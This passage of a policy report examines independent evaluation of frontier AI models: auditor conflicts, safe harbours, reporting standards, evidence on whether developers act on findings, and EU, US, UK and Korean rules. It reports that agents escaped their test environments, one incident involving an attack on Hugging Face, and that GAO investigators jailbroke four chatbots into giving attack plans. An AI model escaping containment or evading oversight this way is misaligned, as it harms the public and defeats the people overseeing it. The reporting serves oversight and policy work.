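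Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators be required to disclose their financial relationships, and that people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction, be required to wait for a set period. They also recommend standard contracts, which would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an organisation's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the US.

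They say it is also urgent to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the company. Developers could pay into a common fund, with a separate body choosing the evaluator for each job. A company would then neither choose its evaluator nor pay it directly, although the body might choose people who don't know the systems well.

Good evaluators are scarce, so many of them have ties to the companies or to each other. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI. Apollo's pilot builds on joint research with OpenAI into ways to prevent scheming, so Apollo knows the subject well but will be judging a company it has worked with closely. Transluce will report its working conditions under a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose chair is Transluce's head of governance. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has contributors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which could gain work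 and influence if its recommendations were widely adopted. The paper says that being listed as an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

A sceptic might think that shared beliefs threaten evaluators' independence more than money does. Many evaluators read the same research as developers' safety staff and fear the same catastrophes. This could make them too trusting of staff who seem to share their values, or too quick to find danger because they already expect it.

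METR's November reports don't fully fit either suspicion. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold but agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions on acceleration matched his own. That is mildly reassuring, but people with similar assumptions can easily make the same mistake. The best reply to the suspicion would be to let people with different views check the evidence, but the redactions prevent this. Evaluators from other backgrounds could also help. Anthropic is working with Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

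### Researchers without an agreement

University researchers who study commercial models often have no contract with the developer, so the developer can't edit their findings. But they may have no legal protection. To test a model's safeguards, a researcher has to ask for things the model is supposed to refuse, which may break the provider's terms of use. The provider could then close the researcher's account mid-study or threaten to sue. Researchers may also risk criminal charges in security research, where testing an agent could affect somebody else's computer.

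Some researchers may therefore avoid the most useful experiments or keep quiet about what they find. Large evaluators can negotiate permission in advance, but a doctoral student probably can't. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by using downloadable models, which is one reason academics rely on them, but the results may not apply to the models most people use.

Brundage and colleagues call for targeted safe harbours, meaning promises or laws that protect people who do safety research in good faith. A developer could promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and not to close their accounts. It can't promise that they won't be prosecuted, so governments would have to act as well.

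The safe harbour would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. It should cover a researcher who reports a new jailbreak privately, for example, but probably not one who posts it online with instructions. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone is harmed but nobody is legally responsible. It is difficult to write rules that deter reckless testing but that auditors can follow without a large legal department. If only accredited organisations qualified, the safe harbour would do little for independent academics.

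### Too few people for the work

Evaluators also need time to use the access they get. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack over six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, despite the errors that Greenblatt described. If Apollo's six people work full time over four months, they will have roughly 500 person-days, or about 125 for each of the four claims they are examining.

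Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that banks have whole teams of inspectors and decades of established procedure. More access also means more to read, so the team may spend most of its capacity keeping up. The comparison is also weak because bank inspectors work for an authority that can order changes, while METR can only publish its findings.

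A small team can sometimes learn a lot by reviewing the developer's evidence instead of running new tests. For a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the report's public version. METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such a review needs little computing power and can find gaps in the company's reasoning. But it can't detect errors in the underlying data unless the evaluators can also see or repeat the tests.

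Computing costs are another obstacle. When OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing, it solves the immediate problem but makes Transluce dependent on OpenAI to do its work. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to fund research into cheaper and more thorough auditing methods. Until such methods exist, most evaluators will have to leave some important questions unexamined.

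The French institute INESIA advises starting with the decision that a test will inform. Suppose, for example, that a developer has already decided to release a model with its strictest safeguards against hacking. An evaluator with one week could measure the model's hacking skills again, but even a much higher score might not change the release plan. It would probably be better to spend the week trying to break the safeguards, because a serious failure could still delay the release.

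Evaluators need to know how a developer makes its decisions to choose well which tests to examine. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how test results affect model releases. Transluce could then concentrate on the tests that OpenAI relies on.

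## How are findings reported, and does anyone act on them?

Most people who rely on an evaluation see only a report about the tests, often written by the developer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that 68% were internal.

### What a reader needs to know

NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a result describes one system tested under one procedure. If either changes, the score can change even if the model stays the same. For instance, a model may score differently with its reasoning effort set to "high" instead of "max", and reports don't always mention the setting.

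ISED lists the minimum that evaluators should disclose, including their purpose, their methods, the exact system and any conflicts of interest. Together with the problems in earlier sections, this suggests six things to look for in a report:

| Item | What the report should explain | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the evaluators wanted to find out, and about which users | Readers apply a result for experts to beginners |
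| Tested system | Model version, tools, instructions and active safeguards | A refusal looks like a lack of knowledge |
| Set-up | Tasks, scoring, number of attempts and any human comparison | One success in 16 attempts looks like reliable skill |
| Budget | Tokens, time and reasoning setting | A model that ran out of tokens looks incapable |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error and what it covers | Luck looks like progress |
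| Validity checks | Checks for contamination, cheating, faulty questions and grading errors | A remembered answer looks like ability |

Even a careful report can be easy to misread. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5's score on its virology test as 52.0% ± 0.3%, and added that the checkpoint hadn't refused any of the 322 questions. The 0.3 presumably covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions, so it helps readers judge whether a rerun would change the score. It is far too small a margin for predicting how the model would do on other virology problems. If each question is marked simply right or wrong, a sample of 322 gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 percentage points.

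Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers must test models for dangerous skills both before and after adding safeguards, and report both sets of results.

### What developers left out

The most detailed check of developers' reports used STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) bases the standard on an earlier checklist, shortcomings its lead authors had noticed in recent reports, and consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria cover the threat, the test's construction, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with humans and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

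*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled any differences. They sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. McCaslin and Righetti had helped to write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant but weren't neutral about whether the criteria were the right ones.

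For any one benchmark, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. But the companies left out different things. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others.

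No report met the remaining seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question from a benchmark, fully described how the company had elicited the model's best performance, or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

Some of the omissions changed what readers would conclude. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio tested the same models on a harder version that asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier version might hide a difference, as it did when it changed another benchmark.

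Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Their comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons. The report gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan.

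The comparison measures how well the companies reported their tests, not how good the tests were. All three reports came out before STREAM did. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, so other companies' reports were probably worse. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of 2026 system cards.

An older review, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), found different gaps. It scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outsiders, dated from October 2023 to February 2025, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.30 for discussing their limitations and 1.25 for explaining what was tested, but only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Some evaluators now do much better. For example, in its account of testing Claude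 Opus 5.5, METR disclosed what access it had, that it wasn't paid and that Anthropic had the right to edit the summary.

Many reporting formats have been proposed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that developers publish one example question from each biology benchmark, with any hazardous details removed. That would fix one of the seven omissions. But *Evaluation Cards*, which proposes another format, notes that most such formats remain proposals. It attributes this partly to the effort of filling in new forms by hand, which duplicates work that developers already do for their system cards.

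### From a score to a conclusion

A report can include every detail of a test and still not explain why the developer thinks the model is safe enough to release. The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) asked for reasoning that explicitly links each evaluation to a specific risk. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who makes the decisions.

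Suppose a model beats expert virologists on a test, and its developer concludes that it wouldn't help an amateur make a virus. The developer may believe that amateurs lack the necessary hands-on skill, or that its safeguards would block the dangerous questions. Checking the first belief would take something like Hong's laboratory trial, and checking the second would take a serious attempt to break the safeguards. If the report gives only the score and the conclusion, outsiders don't know which belief to check.

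Developers can reasonably reply that a release decision draws on many kinds of evidence, and that a single threshold for one test would be arbitrary. They could still state roughly what evidence would change their decision. OpenAI partly did this for GPT-5.5 by setting a rule to investigate further after a 30% rise in certain biology scores.

Publishing such a rule lets outsiders find its weaknesses. If OpenAI measures the 30% relative to the previous score, three successive models could each improve by 29% without triggering an investigation, even though the score would have more than doubled. A fixed threshold, or a comparison with a much older model, would catch this.

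### What evaluators should keep secret

Full openness would also help attackers. If evaluators publish a working jailbreak, anyone can use it until the developer fixes it, and a set of questions about making weapons may itself be dangerous. ISED recommends maximum transparency by default, with exceptions for hazardous datasets, methods of attack and test questions that might end up in training data.

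It also recommends giving different readers different amounts of detail. After breaking a model's safeguards, an institute might tell the public how long the attack took and what kind of help the model then gave. It could send the prompts to other government institutes and to the developer, which needs them to fix the weakness. If a dataset is too dangerous to publish, evaluators can explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps include some artificial examples.

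Evaluators can also use secret test questions to check whether a model has seen the public ones, by comparing its scores on the two sets. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 equally hard questions, of which 300 are public, and a model scores 80% on the public questions and 65% on the secret ones. The 95% margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. If the evaluators had kept only 50 questions secret, the margin would be more than 13 points, and the same gap would be much weaker evidence.

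ISED says evaluators still disagree about how many test questions to withhold. Developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, and ISED expects that only withholding a large share will substantially reduce this problem. It also supports report templates as long as they stay flexible, because overly rigid standards could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

Secrecy prevents other evaluators from repeating a test, and they may waste time rediscovering an attack that somebody else already knows. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop their jailbreak of GPT-5.5. A less experienced team might find nothing in a week and report that the safeguards seem sound. ISED gives developers and government institutions as examples of trusted recipients, so a university group could easily be left without the details.

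Withholding information can also slow down repairs, as a recent American investigation shows. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It released the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. They got past the safeguards on all four and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

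FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO withheld the prompts for safety reasons and didn't reveal which platform had received which scenario. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asks for any further detail GAO can share, so that it can reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason to keep the prompts from the public, but it has much less reason to keep them from a company whose safeguards failed, because the company has to reproduce the weakness to fix it.

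Readers probably lost less from not knowing the platforms' names. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few tests to compare the platforms, so naming them might have encouraged a ranking that the evidence couldn't support.

### The Belfer Center's count

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, is the broadest attempt so far to find out whether companies act on what outsiders report. It also came out on 18 November, and it covers reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

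The researchers first identified the distinct findings in these reports. They classified a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard according to developers' own published safety frameworks. They then selected the adverse findings that met their predefined criteria for significant risk.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
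| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |

Selecting findings using the developers' own frameworks is sensible, because a company can't easily object that it never accepted the risk as serious. But this probably leaves out many harms that the frameworks don't cover. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found major gaps in the evaluation of AI's effects on society, so there may also be fewer findings about those harms to select from.

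A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. For example, if an institute reported that an agent obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, the developer's action would count if it announced that it had added a filter for invitations because of the report. It wouldn't count if the developer announced only that it had improved its protection against hijacking, or added the filter without telling anyone.

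The study also found documentation that governments had used 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in policy. Only one of those cases involved binding action.

### How much does the 86% prove?

The study counts public responses, and much of a developer's work on safeguards is private, so the study doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious problems that outsiders found. NPR quotes Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a company decides whether to release a model. The public may never hear about those fixes.

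The result therefore depends heavily on how many findings developers fixed privately. If they had quietly fixed 65 of the 154 findings that have no documented response, they would have acted on 90 of the 179, just over half. If they had fixed none of those 154, they would have acted on 25, and the public evidence is compatible with either total.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of AI risk management at the world's largest companies, has the same difficulty. It relies on public documents and says that it has therefore probably underestimated what companies do. It warns that it could also have overestimated this, because a company that acknowledges a risk hasn't necessarily done anything effective about it. The researchers suggest interviewing companies and collecting incident reports, which would help here too.

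Some findings may lack a response for reasons other than neglect. A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and in other cases it may have replaced the model by the time a report on it appears. Companies also had little time to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out in November. A company might also have a good reason to think a finding is wrong, because many evaluations have faults.

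On the other hand, companies have some incentive to publicise their fixes, since fixing a fault quickly makes them look responsible. Their silence is therefore evidence that they did nothing, but only weak evidence, because announcing a fix also means admitting the fault and might draw attackers to customers who still use the old version.

The figures from Casper and colleagues do support their narrower conclusion that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can verify and trace to a finding. Even if developers often fix problems privately, a hospital that uses an affected model can't take those fixes into account, and an evaluator with a week for testing doesn't know which old weaknesses to recheck.

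### When developers did respond

After UK AISI, a government institute, discovered a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards and publicly credited the institute. However, UK AISI couldn't verify the final version of the updated safeguards. Even a public response like this can leave outsiders unsure whether the weakness is gone.

The four companies' replies to GAO are harder to assess. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, wrote that it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests, including moderation and safety-related training. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also described protections it had added since then, and that Google pointed to continuing improvements. These may be real improvements, but the companies might have made them without GAO's investigation. Under the Belfer study's definition,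 most such statements would probably be too general to count.

OpenAI offered more specific evidence. It reran the requests behind 325 of the responses in GAO's tests on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. Reusing the same requests is also likely to make the new model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their requests after a refusal, as the software in Chen's study of browser agents did.

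One company suspended a GAO investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

GAO's investigation may have more effect on policy. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested it, is about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and has said that one of its first hearings will be on AI risks. A hearing would pressure the companies but wouldn't require them to change anything.

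### How other industries handle findings

The Belfer study also compares AI evaluators with established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies might respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms, inspired by those industries, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

In the calendar invitation example, the evaluator would have a right to test the agent. The developer would have to reply to the finding by a deadline and then fix the weakness. Someone other than the developer would check the fix and test the agent again after the next major update. With GPT-5.5, UK AISI did not finish verifying the fix before the release, and it had no evident power to delay the release until it could.

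Some bodies that oversee other industries can compel companies to act. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer has answered its questions, and a bank supervisor can order a bank to change its practices. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can't force airlines to follow its recommendations, but it publicly tracks how the recipients respond. AI evaluators could track responses to their own recommendations in the same way without new legal powers, although developers could still decline to answer.

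The comparison has limits because drug regulators can rely on decades of experience with clinical trials, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about what many of their tests measure. If developers had to fix every adverse finding, they would spend some of their time on faults in the tests. A duty to respond could avoid this by letting developers dispute a finding publicly and give their reasons. Anthropic, for example, questioned whether GAO had shown that AI gave the investigators any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. Readers can learn from such an exchange even if the company changes nothing.

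AI models also change much faster than medicines or aircraft. If a developer had a year to respond, it might withdraw the model before then, and the model's successor could have the same weakness. The deadlines would have to be short, and the follow-up would have to cover successor models.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends giving the full findings, including confidential information, to both the evaluated company and an oversight body, so that the company remains accountable for any corrective action. The public would get a statement with required sections on the evaluation's scope, result and limitations. A business that uses the model would learn how it performs in its own setting, without receiving the developer's trade secrets.

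*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside a company publish detailed reports at least every three months. Readers can judge more easily from a detailed report than from a summary whether a proposed fix is adequate, but a detailed report takes more work and is more likely to expose weaknesses or trade secrets. Since developers can often redact reports, the paper also calls for clearer commitments about what evaluators will disclose, and for guarantees that developers can't block the findings. If the reports also listed which earlier findings the developer had fixed, disputed or left unanswered, researchers would have to infer less from a company's silence.

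## What do laws and government agreements require, and where do they diverge?

Developers can turn down most outside requests for access, repairs and fuller reports, because few of the people asking have legal authority over them. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that require some of these things. The US federal government and Britain still rely mainly on agreements that companies can decline to sign.

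### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest testing duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, which have many uses and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations).

The Act sets out duties in general terms, and CSET describes the accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as operational guidance on how to meet them. Companies can also show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and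 Meta didn't sign at all, but the Act still applies to both.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers testing. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity:** The result is accurate for the conditions of the test. Evaluators might show this with large enough samples and by keeping test questions out of the training data.
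- **External validity:** The result also holds outside the test. Evaluators might document how the test environment differs from the real world.
- **Reproducibility:** Other people get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.

A test can be strong on one of these criteria and weak on another. For example, UK AISI's practice-network results are probably reproducible, but the small number of attempts weakens their internal validity and the lack of defenders weakens their external validity.

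The appendix also requires developers to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they worry about could. Their evaluation teams should have enough computing power and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

Developers must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must either have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The other is for a developer that looks for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none who are qualified. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

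To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, within a "negligible" margin of error. With no margin, if the two models were equally capable and the developer ran ten benchmarks with independent random errors, the new model would score no higher on all ten only about once in 1,000 times (0.5<sup>10</sup>). The exception therefore depends heavily on what counts as negligible, which the Code doesn't quantify.

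Before release, the developer sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. None of the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues compared specified what result would have proved the company wrong, so this requirement is an improvement for the regulator. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

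The Code also provides for independent testing after release. Developers promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. A developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This resembles the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues want, but the developer chooses the evaluators using criteria it writes itself.

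### What the Commission has done with its powers

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The 3% is the larger sum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

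So far, the Commission has mainly asked questions, sending its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the models that had got out of their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were possible.

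It isn't clear that the Act covers those incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think it doesn't apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if the model gets out and affects the EU market.

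Even if a court accepted the official's view, the Act would apply only after containment had failed, so it would do little to make a dangerous test safer. By contrast, the Code's signatories agree to manage risks during development as well.

The AI Office is also small for the job. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit has 36 staff, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. A new panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

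*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urges EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their evaluation results and computing power. The signatories worry that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A 36-person unit could probably rerun a few important tests, but not most of the tests in every report.

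### The American federal government

No federal law requires developers to let anyone test their models before release. CAISI tests them under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

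The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
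2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could meet their commitments with very different audits. Neither the public nor the government is guaranteed a copy of the results.

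On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced a timetable. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against, and the first board reviews may have little to examine.

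Even so, the Accord has already had some effect. OpenAI wrote in a blog post, quoted by ITPro, that its work with outside evaluators also supports its commitments under the Accord. It would be hard to show, though, that OpenAI signed the agreements for that reason. The Accord also includes Meta, which declined to sign the European Code.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and when they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

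New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring annual audits from 2028.

Two other California bills concern those who evaluate AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would publish information about them. Legislators often amend such bills heavily, so any final law could differ.

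SB 813 would give developers a good reason to seek an outside opinion, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. If the certifier missed something, a victim could find it harder to win compensation. Enrolment under AB 1405 would let the public see who the auditors are, but wouldn't by itself show that they are good at the work.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests models. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models in an exploitable environment without proper oversight, even though it knew the models were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

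The suit relies on older and more general law than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. SB 53 might not have helped much, because its definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these.

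The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI reportedly told the state that it had lost control of agents about 80 times during testing. If the court counted each time as one violation, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. The court might count violations differently, but the other remedies probably matter more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to have monitoring systems and secure test environments.

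OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The claim that others have the same problem is largely true, since Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed similar failures, but it is a weak defence if the testing was careless. No court has ruled on the allegations.

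The case could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. The figure of more than 80 comes from OpenAI itself, and it isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks. If other developers expect a full count to be used against them in a complaint, they may define "incident" as narrowly as they can. The European Code tries to prevent this by recognising that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. But companies would have little reason to improve if a state never acted on what it learned.

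### Britain and South Korea

UK AISI is one of the most experienced government testing teams, but Britain has no law on advanced AI that requires developers to cooperate with it. It depends on their goodwill for early access, and it didn't get Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter cited UK AISI as a model for recruitment. It pays technical staff far more than is usual in government and has hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

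South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of systems that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and meet some further criteria to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, and the government said it would hold off on fines for at least the first year.

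The table compares the arrangements that apply by January 2027.

| | Who is covered | What they have to do | Who does the testing | When | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test for weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation risks, and test safeguards | The developer and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | Before release, with further checks afterwards | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
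| **White House Accord** | Six companies that signed | Monitor models and audit the controls | An internal team and an outside auditor | During training and use | A committee of the company's board |
| **California (SB 53)** | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Follow a published framework and summarise risk assessments | The developer; outsiders are optional | By the time of release | The public; a state agency gets some reports |
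| **New York (RAISE Act)** | Large developers | Publish safety protocols and report incidents | The developer | From 1 January 2027 | The public; the state gets incident reports |
| **Britain** | Developers that agree to take part | Whatever they agree with UK AISI | UK AISI | Often in the last week or so before release | The government and the developer; the public sometimes |
| **South Korea** | Developers of systems above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that meet further criteria | Assess and reduce risks | The developer | Throughout the system's life | The science ministry |

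### One model under three laws

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $3 billion wants to release a model in Europe, California and Illinois in spring 2028. It trained the model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so both the EU's rules and California's apply. (At 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the model would be above the EU's threshold but below California's.)

The developer tests the model for hacking skill, and an outside evaluator spends 20 business days doing the same. Both keep full transcripts. The developer includes the results in its report to the AI Office and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. For California, it can publish a summary of the same tests, without repeating them, and mention the evaluator's part in them.

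Illinois's annual audit requirement is harder to satisfy with the same material. Auditors usually examine what a company did over a period, such as whether managers followed the company's own safety rules, and a hacking test doesn't measure that. The Code requires developers to assess whether they are following their safety frameworks, normally at least once a year, and an Illinois auditor could use the records behind that assessment. But developers can do the European assessment themselves, so the auditor would have to check it.

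| Evidence | EU | California | Illinois | Can the developer reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
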